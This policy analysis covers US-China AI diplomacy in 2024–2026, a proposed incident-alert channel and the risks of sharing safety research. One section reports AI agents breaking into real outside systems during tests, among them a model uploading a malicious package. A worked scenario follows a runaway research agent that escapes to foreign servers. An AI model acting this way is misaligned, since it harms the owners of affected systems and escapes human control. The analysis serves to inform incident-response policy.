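The United States and China held their first official talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Presidents Biden and Xi had agreed to them at their meeting in San Francisco the previous November. The Americans sent technical specialists led by Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department. China sent political and foreign policy officials, and the conversation drifted towards politics and trade, according to MacCarthy and Schonander. They describe military uses of AI as the main subject. Singer says that the Americans came to discuss the most extreme risks, while the Chinese wanted export controls lifted. All three writers blame the mismatch between the delegations for how the talks went.

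The governments' own statements differed in a similar way. The White House said it had raised concerns about the misuse of AI, including by China, while Beijing said it had objected to American restrictions on Chinese AI. The Biden administration left office eight months later without holding a second round. According to Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026), the second round never reached the agenda under President Trump, and the dialogue stalled.

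The best-known result of the Biden years came in Lima in November 2024, when Biden and Xi affirmed the need to keep humans in control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. MacCarthy and Schonander point out that this was not a formal agreement and that neither side made its own restraint depend on the other's. The two governments negotiated when and how to announce the policy, but not whether to follow it.

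The statement also covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. It does not rule out using an AI system to report a supposed attack, rank targets or draft options for a president who has minutes to choose, although a false warning is one of the likelier ways for AI to start a nuclear war. An advantage over later understandings is that both governments published the statement, so each can quote it to the other.

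### Why Washington changed its mind

The Trump administration showed little interest in reviving the dialogue until spring 2026. MacCarthy and Schonander date the turning point to 7 April, when Anthropic announced Mythos and restricted access to it. Bessent called the previous month's progress "a step change in the power of one large language model". He had also warned that attackers could use AI against American banks on a large scale.

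This kind of danger gave the US government a new reason to care about AI safety in China. A technological lead doesn't protect an American bank from a criminal who downloads a Chinese model, and Singer expected Chinese models to reach similar abilities soon. Bessent also expected large jumps in ability from Google and OpenAI.

Chinese officials also changed their view of Mythos, according to Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*. They first treated it as American hype, or as a pretext for restricting Chinese access. They then began to worry that American companies would develop powerful hacking tools and keep them from China, leaving Chinese telephone networks and logistics systems exposed. They had some reason to worry, because Anthropic included no Chinese institution in Project Glasswing and Amodei refused a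 Chinese think tank's request for access.

A change in personnel and American confidence about AI also contributed to the talks. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, moved to a part-time advisory role in March, and Bessent became the administration's main spokesman on AI talks. Bessent said that the United States could discuss AI with China because "we are in the lead", which made the talks easier to defend at home. But each good Chinese model weakens this stated reason for talking.

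By September, American companies were adding to the pressure. Amodei had announced a slowdown, and OpenAI called on governments to set up secure channels for sharing warnings about new threats. According to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026), such remarks helped create the conditions for the Washington summit.

### Three summits and two sets of records

Trump and Xi met three times between May and November 2026. The two governments' accounts of what they decided about AI differ each time.

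| Summit | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing, 13–15 May | Nothing on AI in the White House fact sheet; remarks by Trump and Bessent to reporters | Agreement to launch a government-to-government dialogue on AI |
| Washington, 23–25 September | A "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", with the next exchange "by November" | A "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", with the next exchange "in November" |
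| Shenzhen, 19 November | Agreement, according to Bessent, that humans must be involved in military decisions | A call by Xi for coordination on AI safety risks; nothing on military AI |

The White House's account of the Beijing summit, *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), covers Iran, rare earths, beef, poultry and 200 Boeing aircraft, but not AI. The American record on AI consists of comments to the media. Bessent told CNBC that the two countries would set up a protocol on best practices to keep powerful models away from "non-state actors", such as terrorists and criminals. Trump told reporters on the flight home that he and Xi had "talked about possibly working together for guardrails". China's foreign ministry confirmed the dialogue on 19 May, four days after the summit, but neither government published an agenda.

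Four months later, on 20 September, the two sides held talks on AI in New York as part of their eighth round of trade consultations. China's commerce ministry called this the first dialogue on AI under the trade consultation mechanism, according to *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (Global Times, 2026). The earlier Geneva meeting had taken place outside that mechanism. On the American side, Bessent focused on a channel for warning of AI incidents, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026).

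The New York talks apparently settled little else. People involved in the Chinese negotiations told 玉渊谭天 (Yuyuan Tantian), a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster, that time had been very short and that both sides planned to take up specific questions in November (*中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, 2 October).

Days after the New York talks, the presidents endorsed the dialogue and the incident channel in Washington. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists them seventh among eight outcomes. A separate note says the two militaries will conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". Foreign minister Wang Yi said the leaders had agreed to use the dialogue to prevent the misuse of AI, according to Guangming Online's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026).

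The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) has almost the same text on AI as the Chinese list, as the quotations in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) show, but replaces "AI" with "SI". The White House said that both sides had agreed to use "SI", Trump's preferred term, but the Chinese list never uses it. The difference hardly matters while both sides mean the same systems, but it could cause confusion, because a dialogue about superintelligence in the researchers' sense would exclude every model that either country has tested so far.

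**Shenzhen.** The third meeting lasted an hour and took place during a summit of Pacific economies. China's account, Xinhua's *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (2026), includes one sentence on AI from Xi, who said that the two countries should strengthen communication and coordination, guard against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control at all times. Xinhua reports that Trump listed farm products, energy and superintelligence as areas for more cooperation. The presidents also agreed to draw up an action plan for the whole relationship, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026).

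### The military understanding

A day after the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent described a further agreement on CNBC, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). By his account, Trump and Xi both accepted that a human must be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes". He also said that SI should not be autonomous "for major military actions". Later in the interview he put it differently, saying that no major military operation should be launched without human involvement.

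These versions are not equivalent. A rule on any military decision would forbid the automatic guns that already defend warships against incoming missiles, while a rule on major operations would permit them and, depending on what counts as major, much else. "Involved" is just as vague, since it could mean that a commander plans an attack with help from software, or that an officer has ten seconds to approve a list of targets the software has chosen. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how the understanding will work.

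The Chinese account doesn't mention it. The omission doesn't prove that Bessent was wrong, because such accounts are selective and Xi's sentence about human control could easily cover weapons. Perhaps Xi repeated his usual formula and the Americans understood it as a promise about war. Xinhua names four Chinese officials who attended, including the foreign minister and the vice-premier in charge of trade, but none from the armed forces.

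The agreement covers far more than the 2024 nuclear statement, but it is weaker until Beijing confirms it. An American diplomat who accused China of breaking it could cite only an interview with the US Treasury secretary.

### The November round and the Miami meeting

The two sides had enough to discuss in November. Yuyuan Tantian gave three subjects that the talks could take up:

- **Definitions:** Which risks count as major, and which behaviour by a model counts as a serious loss of control.
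- **Incidents:** Which ones a government must report, how quickly and with what information, and what happens if it doesn't.
- **Participation:** How to give China a full part in the discussion and let more countries be heard.

Like China's list, the one Bessent gave in a speech on 10 November included incidents. He also expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. The plan contained no commitment to slow AI development, according to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026). His item on testing fits fairly well with China's first item, since two testing teams can't compare results until they agree on what to look for. The legal scholar Gilad Abiri (2026), in *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, goes further and proposes that the governments next discuss what developers must do before they release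 a system.

It is unclear whether this discussion took place. The round was still due on 17 November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). A week later, five days after the presidents had met, Caixin published Abiri's article with a caption that still described the next dialogue as set for November. By early December there was no public report that the round had taken place or that either government had cancelled it.

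The governments may have held the promised November round without announcing it, or they may count the Shenzhen summit as that round. Bessent had said beforehand that the summit would advance the dialogue. But the two presidents could not have covered testing methods and definitions of risk in an hour when they also had to discuss Iran, Taiwan, farm trade and drugs. If the summit was the November round, the technical dialogue has still not begun.

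Trump and Xi expect to meet for a fourth time in 2026 at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. Neither government has announced anything on AI for that meeting. The presidents will have to deal with tariff cuts on about $30 billion of goods in each direction and a trade truce that expires on 10 January 2027 (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). Bessent said he was approaching the meeting with "a very realistic point of view".

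### AI safety in the hands of trade negotiators

Attaching AI to the trade consultations had practical advantages. The trade teams already knew each other, met regularly and could get a subject onto a summit's agenda. A new forum might have taken a year to reach that point. Bessent also had his own reason to care, since he fears AI could be used to attack the financial system he is responsible for.

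His concern about banks shaped the focus of the talks. Bessent presented the protocol as protection against criminals and terrorists. According to Fudan University, this moved attention away from military competition between the two governments and towards a threat both could agree on. This framing probably made the talks possible, but it leaves out some of the most dangerous uses of AI, those by the two governments themselves, such as hacking each other's power grids. Neither the Treasury nor China's commerce ministry has any authority over military or intelligence agencies.

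Trade officials also have little technical knowledge of AI, so an exchange on testing would need staff from CAISI, which is part of the Commerce Department. That department has its own view of China, and its secretary, Howard Lutnick, has differed with Bessent over chip restrictions. On the Chinese side, the commerce ministry, rather than the Cyberspace Administration, announced the New York dialogue.

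In July there was a rumour that China might instead send Cai Qi, one of the most senior leaders in the Communist Party. Triolo said that political authority would help only if both sides also brought experts on AI, hacking and intelligence. Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng would need the same experts. The problems at Geneva could recur even if both delegations now have equal rank, because trade negotiators on both sides may not know how to test a model.

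The greatest risk is that the two governments start trading AI safety measures for concessions on other issues. China could offer such measures in return for chips, and Singer thinks Washington should reject that deal now, as it did in 2024. McGuire, who favours tougher export controls, agrees with MacCarthy and Schonander that the safety talks should not cover those controls. In practice, the same people handle both subjects. In his interview after Shenzhen, Bessent moved from military AI to "dangerous" Chinese models, and then to chip sales and American rules issued days before the summit. A Chinese official would find it hard to treat these subjects as unrelated.

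The connection between the AI talks and the trade truce can also help, because neither government has much reason to walk out of the talks while both want the truce to last. If the truce ends, however, a trade dispute over soybeans or rare earths could halt discussions about biological weapons.

### What each government wants

After agreeing to the incident channel in September, Trump said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Around the Shenzhen meeting, he also warned that regulation could hamper innovation, as Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026) reports.

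But his administration is open to some global standards. In May, Bessent said that the United States would put American best practices and values into AI and then "roll those out to the world". Under this plan, common rules would spread through American products rather than through an international body in which China has a vote.

Xi speaks about safety much more readily. In Washington he said that the two countries had the "capability and responsibility" to develop and manage AI for good. His government regards the bilateral dialogue as only one part of governing AI worldwide. When a reporter asked on 28 September whether the dialogue would be enough, the foreign ministry spokesman replied that China wanted to uphold the United Nations as the main channel and was also willing to keep talking to the United States, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through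 inter-governmental dialogue* (2026).

Xi's statements would reassure more people if they included a limit that China would accept. So far they haven't, and Beijing has rejected American calls for a slowdown. China also has its own interests. It would have more support at the UN than in a US-led group. Lee expects it to speed up the use of AI agents while writing safeguards for them.

These aims conflict more over who should write the rules than over what the rules should prevent. Both governments want to keep terrorists away from dangerous models and to have early warning of a serious incident, and both speak of human control. A dialogue limited to those subjects could proceed without settling the role of the UN. China's wish to involve more countries could complicate such a dialogue, because American officials could see it as an attempt to move the talks into a forum where the United States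 has less influence.

### Progress or ceremony?

Singer makes a good case for trying official talks again. In 2024 only the Americans wanted to discuss extreme risks. Since then Shanghai AI Lab has built its own tests for such risks, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, found its results similar to his company's. Chinese experts would therefore have something to contribute to a technical meeting. Singer also notes that neither government can contain these dangers alone.

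Others see value in regular meetings. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a think tank in Beijing, told the Associated Press that personal diplomacy between the leaders matters, but he gave more weight to the working-level contacts, military dialogue and crisis mechanisms, which suggest an effort to make stability last. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) includes his comment and also says that the Washington summit produced no major breakthroughs. His argument is reasonable, since working-level offices may keep operating after a president's term ends and his goodwill no longer helps, but it depends on the working-level meetings actually taking place.

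Some observers doubt that the two governments want more than the appearance of cooperation. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told ABC News that both have an interest in avoiding a catastrophe but have also declared how much AI matters to their rivalry, which makes it "very difficult to take aggressive action together". The news report *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026) described the Washington visit as "marked more by pomp than substance".

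The record since May mostly supports the sceptics. After three summits, there is no published list of participants, no shared definition of a major risk and no report of a meeting between the two countries' model testers. Only one side has reported the most ambitious result, which concerns military AI. The governments have mostly announced that they intend to talk, which they had already announced in 2023.

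The talks were never meant to restrain anyone, so it would be a mistake to judge them by whether they have. They also required very little of either country. The United States gave up no chips or secrets, and China accepted no limits on its companies. A dialogue on these terms is worth having even if officials only learn whom to call.

A better test will come after the trade truce runs out on 10 January. If tariffs return and the testers still meet, the dialogue will have become useful in its own right, but if it ends with the truce, it was probably part of the trade talks all along.

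## A channel for warning of AI incidents

The channel for AI incidents that the two governments announced in September 2026 is a confidence-building measure, a limited step that lowers the risk of misreading a rival. In *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, Lim and Kok (2026) quote Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University, who argues that such a channel requires only an acceptance that both countries are vulnerable, not mutual trust.

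### What the governments have left open

Bessent proposed the channel to Vice-Premier He Lifeng on 20 September. He called it a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security, according to ABC News' *Bessent* (2026). *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he presented it as a way to communicate rather than a treaty. Chinese officials did not respond publicly until 26 September, when Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported their agreement in one sentence, the same length the White House gave it.

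American officials have described the channel's scope in several ways. In September Bessent spoke of threats to national security, while the White House fact sheet referred to "SI incidents" of any kind. By November Bessent spoke of "serious incidents" and, as EconoTimes reports, of each side warning about its own models.

These versions would treat some cases differently. Suppose a criminal in a third country downloads a Moonshot model and uses it to attack an American bank. The attack could threaten American security, but it is unclear whether the model still counts as China's once anyone can run it. Moonshot probably wouldn't know about the attack. After the Shenzhen summit, Bessent complained that attackers were using "dangerous" Chinese models, according to AsiaOne. Washington may therefore want the channel to cover such cases, even though Beijing would have little to report.

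Most of the practical details are also missing:

- **Trigger:** Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, found no definition of an incident in the White House fact sheet. China hasn't published one.
- **Staff:** Neither government has named an office to send and receive messages. The two militaries are preparing their own memorandum on crisis communication, so an incident in a military system could belong to either line.
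- **Speed:** Bessent wants warnings to be prompt, but the governments have announced no deadline.
- **Form:** A warning could be a telephone call or a written message, in either language.
- **Response:** The receiver has no stated duty to acknowledge a warning, investigate it or keep it secret.

By early December, neither government had announced that the channel was open. Trump told NBC in Shenzhen that he and Xi both favoured "at least minimum guardrails", but that "we didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI* (2026). Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, has warned that the dialogue must not "drift toward global governance", as Stan reports. His position probably rules out an international office to run the channel, but not a simple line between duty desks in the two governments.

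China's state broadcaster called for separating "genuine" security threats from mere technological competition, a distinction that could be a starting point for defining the trigger. *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), from the American think tank Center for American Progress, recommends that the two governments define "genuine" threats narrowly at first and widen the definition later. The proposal concerns when to slow AI development, but the same approach suits an alert channel. A narrow definition would exclude the release of a strong new model or a dispute over distillation, in which one company trains its model on another's outputs. Officials could then use the channel without starting an argument about the whole rivalry.

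### Earlier channels and whether anyone used them

Washington and Moscow set up a direct link in 1963, after the Cuban Missile Crisis, during which American officials had needed about 12 hours to receive and decode one of Khrushchev's messages. The two governments used the link repeatedly. It was a pair of teleprinters, not the red telephone many people imagine. Writing gave the sender time to choose words carefully, and each side wrote in its own language and left translation to the receiver. Operators exchanged test messages every hour so that they would quickly discover a fault.

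American and Soviet leaders first used the hotline in a crisis during the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967, when they exchanged about 20 messages. After Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the USS Liberty, President Johnson told the Soviet leadership that American aircraft flying towards the area were going to investigate. Soviet radar operators could have seen the aircraft but not their purpose. An AI alert would similarly explain activity that the other side can detect but may misread.

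American officials have often failed to get an answer from China in a crisis. Lim and Kok write that American officials couldn't reach their Chinese counterparts after American planes bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade by mistake in 1999. In April 2001, an American surveillance plane landed on Hainan island after colliding with a Chinese fighter, whose pilot died. American diplomats and officers spent hours trying to reach someone who could speak for the Chinese government. China held the 24 crew members for 11 days.

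The Chinese and US defence ministries set up a dedicated telephone link in 2008. In February 2023, just after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon off South Carolina, the US defence secretary requested a secure call, and his Chinese counterpart refused. China's defence ministry later said the United States had not created the proper atmosphere. Better equipment would not have changed that answer, because Chinese officials seem reluctant to talk before the leadership has settled its position, and they may think taking a call rewards the caller.

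An AI channel should work even if no senior official wants to talk. A written message can arrive without anyone agreeing to a conversation. A duty officer should be able to acknowledge it without political approval, on the understanding that this confirms only that it arrived.

Presidents Obama and Xi agreed in 2015 to create a cyber hotline, mainly for cases where one side's request for help with a hacking investigation had stalled. Officials had set it up by 2016 and promised in 2017 to make good use of it. Neither government has published an example of its use in a crisis, and the law enforcement dialogue that supported it later lapsed. The AI channel could lapse in the same way if the trade consultations that support it broke down.

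Soviet officials kept the 1986 Chernobyl accident secret for two days, until workers at a Swedish power plant detected the radiation. Five months later, governments adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, which both the United States and China have joined. Members must promptly report the time, place and nature of any accident that may affect another country, then supply updates on the likely cause and on protective measures. Each member must also name a contact point. Governments have used the convention, but unevenly.

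After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Japan reported to the International Atomic Energy Agency, although the agency's head pressed it for better information. In the autumn of 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected radioactive ruthenium that scientists traced to the southern Urals, but Russia denied that an accident had happened there. The convention on early notification of nuclear accidents could not force Russia to admit anything, but the stations had already alerted other countries. AI incidents are harder to detect from outside, because a runaway agent breaking into a server can look like any other hacker.

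### Which incidents in 2026 deserved a call?

Several companies' models entered real outside systems during tests in 2026. A sensible rule would be to send an urgent alert only if an incident has reached the other country or easily could, and if a warning would help that country limit the damage or avoid mistaking the incident for an attack. Other incidents can wait for a routine report.

| Incident | Urgent alert? |
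|---|---|
| Some 700 OpenAI agents hacked the model-hosting company Hugging Face in July | Yes. Chinese developers publish models there, and an operation of that size could look like a government's work |
| Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository | Yes, unless staff removed it before anyone in China could install it |
| Anthropic's models broke into outside systems in three other cases | Only if the intrusion affected Chinese systems |
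| A Meta model hacked a company | Only if the company had systems or customers at risk in China |
| Google's Gemini hacked three companies | The same |

Anthropic described its four cases in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, and the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. Anthropic judged that the models had acted recklessly but found no attempt at concealment. A foreign government would want to know these findings quickly, because they suggest an accident rather than an operation that someone ordered. CNN and The Indian Express reported the Meta and Google cases in August and September.

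Under this rule, the summer's incidents would have produced about two urgent alerts, plus any for victims in China, which is a manageable number. If every failed test triggered a call, duty officers would soon stop paying attention, and companies would have more reason to hide small failures. Both sides would send messages, since a Moonshot model also acted outside the limits of its tests that summer.

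### A case from discovery to reply

Suppose that at 9 pm on a Friday in Washington, which is 10 am on Saturday in Beijing, security staff at an American developer discover that one of its research agents is running on rented servers near Shanghai.

**At 9 pm, the developer tries to locate the model.** An agent consists of a model and the software that carries out the model's decisions. If only the software is in China and the model is still on the developer's servers, the developer can cut the connection itself. If the weights are in China too, somebody there has to stop the agent. Staff may need an hour to find out where the model is, and the developer should report the incident without waiting for the answer.

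At 10 pm, the developer tries to tell the government, but it may not know whom to call. California's 2025 law on frontier AI gives companies 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. These deadlines are far too long for a warning. Chinese rules in force since November 2025 give most network operators four hours to report a serious cybersecurity incident. Beijing would therefore probably hear about a Chinese AI agent in Virginia sooner than Washington would hear about the agent in this case.

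**At 11 pm, officials must decide whether to send an alert.** The Treasury negotiated the channel, but CAISI has the model testers, and the intelligence agencies may want to watch the agent before anyone disturbs it. Each office has a plausible reason to wait. A default rule could prevent delay by having the warning go out two hours after the developer's report unless a named official stops it.

**Midnight: send the first message.** It should be short and cover only what the receiver needs in order to act.

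| Part of the message | Example | What China can check |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | Duty desk, alert number and code | The code, against one exchanged in advance |
| Event | An American company's AI agent has been active since 6:20 pm, Washington time | Activity logs at the hosting company |
| Location | Addresses of the known servers | Whether the servers exist and who rents them |
| Behaviour | It is contacting other machines, with no sign of contact with power or hospital networks | Traffic from the known servers, but not from unknown ones |
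| Intent | No US agency ordered or controls this activity | Nothing directly |
| Steps taken | The developer has cancelled the agent's passwords and stopped related agents | Whether some of the activity has ceased |
| Request | Disconnect the servers and keep the logs | Whether the request matches the behaviour |
| Unknowns | Copies may exist elsewhere | Other servers with similar activity |
| Next update | 4 am, Washington time | Whether it arrives |

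The sender can leave out how the agent got there, what else it can do and which security tools found it. The statement of intent is the most important because it separates an accident from an attack, but it is also the hardest to check. Chinese investigators can judge it only by comparing the other statements with what they find.

**12:30 am: acknowledge and investigate.** The Chinese duty officer confirms receipt and contacts the hosting company. It is early Saturday afternoon in China, so reaching the company may take some time. The company checks that the activity matches the description, then disconnects the servers without erasing them, because erasing them would destroy evidence that could support the American account.

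At 4 am, the two sides exchange updates. China reports which machines it has disconnected and any others the agent contacted. The developer checks whether the activity has stopped. If it continues from another address, the first message was incomplete and the search has to widen. Both sides keep reporting until they agree that they can find no active copies of the agent.

Delay and misunderstanding could disrupt this process at any stage, but the worst problem arises when the agent's weights are on the Chinese servers. The warning then reveals to Beijing where to find one of the most valuable products of American industry. The hosting company could copy the weights before disconnecting the machines, and the United States could not confirm that no copy remained.

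The developer might prefer to delete the files remotely, but breaking into Chinese servers would look like an attack, which is the kind of misunderstanding the channel is meant to prevent. Rewording the message would not solve this problem. Governments will probably use the channel most readily when the model has not spread abroad or its weights are already public. They may stay silent when a private model has spread to a rival's servers, even though that is when the rival most needs a warning.

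### Reasons to stay silent

Even an ordinary alert reveals a weakness, because a rival learns from it that a safeguard failed and roughly how long the developer took to notice. But the alert gives away less when the rival would probably discover the incident anyway, as other countries did with Chernobyl. These incidents are also the ones a rival is most likely to mistake for an attack. The channel can therefore prevent many dangerous misunderstandings even if both governments keep quiet about failures that nobody else would see.

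A government could also abuse the channel by blaming a runaway agent when investigators catch its hackers inside a power company. But to make this believable, it would have to identify the servers and ask the victim to disconnect them, which would end the operation. If the attack then continued, the lie would be fairly obvious. A false alarm could also trick the receiver into shutting down important machines, so staff should disconnect only servers whose behaviour matches the warning.

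Fear of blame is harder to address in the channel's design. Lim and Kok report that on 8 September, three US agencies accused six Chinese companies of "malicious campaigns" to copy American models, probably with the Chinese government's awareness. A Chinese official who remembers this will expect the US to use any admission in its next accusation. The two governments could agree that an alert is not an admission of fault and that neither will publish the other's messages for a fixed period. Nobody could enforce such a promise, but a government that broke it would probably receive fewer warnings afterwards.

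The channel depends on companies telling their own governments about incidents in time. American companies have legal reasons to hesitate. State attorneys general have opened investigations into OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack, according to the Center for American Progress, so a lawyer at another company could reasonably advise saying as little as possible. A Chinese company may worry more about embarrassing officials than about lawsuits.

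Before the September talks, the Americans suggested asking AI companies on both sides to "police themselves" and share information on AI-linked attacks. The Center for American Progress considers self-policing inadequate. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, told Lim and Kok that private companies were missing from the channel. A legal duty to report serious incidents within hours would help, particularly if prosecutors could not use the report itself as evidence against the company but could still investigate the conduct it described.

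Joint exercises should also start inside a company rather than at a ministry, and they could use the Hugging Face hack as a scenario. The Center for American Progress proposed that American officials brief their Chinese counterparts on the hack and take questions. The two sides could go further and replay it from the moment the developer noticed it, timing how long a warning takes to reach the other capital.

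## Sharing safety research without sharing capability

Incident alerts help only after a safeguard has failed, while shared research could prevent the failure. But a method that makes a model safer often makes it more capable too. This side effect, known as capability spillover, is the main American objection to technical safety work with China.

### Why safety methods are dual-use

Reinforcement learning from human feedback is the best-known example. After its first stage of training, a language model can only continue a text, so it may respond to a question with more questions. Developers ask people to choose the better answer from pairs the model has written. They train a second model to predict these choices, then train the language model to give answers that the second model rates highly. If people prefer a refusal to a recipe for nerve gas, the model learns to refuse such requests.

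It also learns to follow instructions and explain things clearly, which is much of what customers pay for. OpenAI found in 2022 that people preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of an ordinary model more than 100 times its size. The method works with any set of preferences. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) points out that a developer could use it to instil Communist Party ideology as easily as respect for freedom.

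Tests for dangerous abilities have a similar problem. In a typical hacking test, a program checks whether the model has found a piece of text hidden on a server. A developer can use the same test to train the model by rewarding it for each success. A biology test might ask a model to find the mistakes in a procedure for growing a virus. Specialists have to write the correct answers, which could help an amateur grow the virus.

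Testers also need to know the most a model can do, so they look for ways to get its best performance. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of telling a model to "think step by step", which improved results on many tasks and is now part of the standing instructions of some reasoning models. They still expect tests to advance AI much less than work aimed directly at capability.

Even research that only tries to understand a model can advance capabilities. RAND notes that studies of how models work internally have in a few cases inspired more efficient designs. These designs are no safer, and they are most valuable to developers who are short of chips, as many in China are.

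A safeguard with no capability spillover can still increase danger if it leads people to take more risks. RAND compares this to giving a driver seatbelts and brakes. An army that trusts its AI more may use it in more weapons, including some for which it is still too unreliable.

### When a small gain in capability is worth it

Sheehan's rule of thumb favours sharing a technique that makes a model 25 percent safer and 2 percent more capable. He is right if the safety gain prevents more harm than the capability gain causes. Let R be the harm that the United States expects from accidents and misuse involving Chinese models, and let K be the harm it suffers when those models become 1 percent more capable. Sharing the technique prevents 0.25R of harm and causes 2K, so it is worthwhile if R is more than eight times K.

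| Case | R | K | Harm avoided | Cost | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous model, mild rivalry | 40 | 1 | 10 | 2 | +8 |
| Fairly harmless model | 4 | 1 | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| Dangerous model with great military value | 40 | 6 | 10 | 12 | −2 |
| Dangerous model that China then uses a third more | 40 | 1 | 0 | 2 | −2 |

The last row shows RAND's seatbelt problem. If each use is 25 percent safer but there are a third more uses, total harm stays the same (0.75 × 4/3 = 1). If the percentages are reversed, so that a technique adds 2 percent to safety and 25 percent to capability, sharing is much worse than not sharing even in the first row, with a gain of 0.8 and a loss of 25.

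A common argument for sharing is that Chinese researchers will discover most of these techniques anyway. RAND partly agrees but replies that a lead of even a few months could matter, especially if AI progress speeds up. Neither point settles whether to share, because if China would need six months to find a technique, withholding it delays both the capability gain and the safety gain by six months. Independent discovery therefore lowers the stakes but doesn't change the comparison between R and K.

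The larger difficulty is that nobody can measure these percentages properly. A test can show that a model resists one kind of attack better, but not that it is 25 percent safer overall. The rule is therefore most useful in extreme cases. Under it, Shanghai AI Lab's training against manipulation should clearly be shared, and a new way to make models plan better should clearly be kept secret, even if its inventors called it safety research.

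### Which research carries the least risk

Bucknall and colleagues name four risks of working with a rival on AI safety. The work could advance dangerous capabilities everywhere, or help the rival more than one's own side. It could reveal secrets about something other than AI, such as the weak points of a power grid. It could also give the rival a chance to do harm, for example by planting a backdoor in shared software. They then rate four areas of research against these risks.

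| Area | Advances AI everywhere | Helps the rival more | Reveals other secrets | Allows sabotage or misuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

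**Protocols**, meaning written procedures and standards, are best suited to sharing because they mostly record what both sides already know. Rivals could agree on what counts as an AI incident, or on how to check that a company protects its model weights, without revealing anyone's security system. The main danger is political, since governments and companies sometimes use standards to favour their own products.

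Verification means checking a claim someone has made, such as how much computing a training run used. This rarely improves a model, and the parties can limit the check to facts they have agreed to disclose. A rival could still build a flaw into the verification tools that lets it fake compliance later. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the tools in the open and paying outsiders to find such flaws.

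Infrastructure includes software and computers for safety research. A shared computing centre could run large experiments that universities can't afford, but a member could also use it to train a harmful model. The other members would have a fairly good chance of noticing, which is an advantage over separate centres.

**Evaluations** are tests of what a model can do and how it behaves. They rank lower mainly because tests on weapons and hacking require expert knowledge that governments want to protect.

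The paper rates no area as high on any risk, so it is a reason to share carefully rather than to refuse. But it compares only the risks of sharing, not the benefits. A protocol based on common knowledge is safe to share largely because a rival would learn little from it. Sheehan, by contrast, thinks that ways of testing for dangerous new abilities, such as finding new pathogens or deliberately evading human control, would be among the most valuable things to exchange.

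A test of whether a model hides its abilities requires no secrets about viruses, so the two countries could share it in detail. For tests involving pathogens, they could compare how they organise the testing but keep the questions secret. Sheehan recommends discussing broader approaches in this way when a technical exchange is too risky.

RAND would be more cautious and mostly avoid technical subjects. It prefers topics such as risk management, red lines and incident reporting, where the United States could also learn from China. All three of the Chinese AI regulations then in force required some form of incident reporting. RAND's advice made more sense in January 2025 than it does now, because Shanghai AI Lab has since published two rounds of its own tests for dangerous abilities. An American refusal to discuss the basic methods would therefore protect very little.

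Chinese and American researchers already work together on AI safety. Bucknall and colleagues find that China overtook Britain in 2017 as the most common foreign partner of American authors on AI safety papers, though most of these papers have no foreign author. Universities usually check a partner's military links and consult sanctions lists. These checks cover who the partner is and the general field of research, but few cover how much a particular safety technique would add to a model's capability.

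### Where the two countries' documents agree

Joint research also needs a subject that both sides care about. Siddiqui and colleagues looked for such subjects in 30 Chinese and 14 American documents, including regulations, standards and company papers. They read them in the original languages and collected 430 passages on risks and ways to govern them. They left out international declarations because they wanted to know what each country tells its own people. Two of the researchers independently graded the overlap on each subject, then resolved their disagreements.

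The overlap was strong on transparency to users, unreliable systems, the use of AI itself to improve safety, and consultation with companies and experts. It was moderate on bias, models whose reasoning nobody can explain, poor cybersecurity and dangerous capabilities. It was also moderate on several remedies, including model testing, outside audits, registration and watermarks. It was weak on privacy, legal liability, formal risk assessments and limits on data or computing power.

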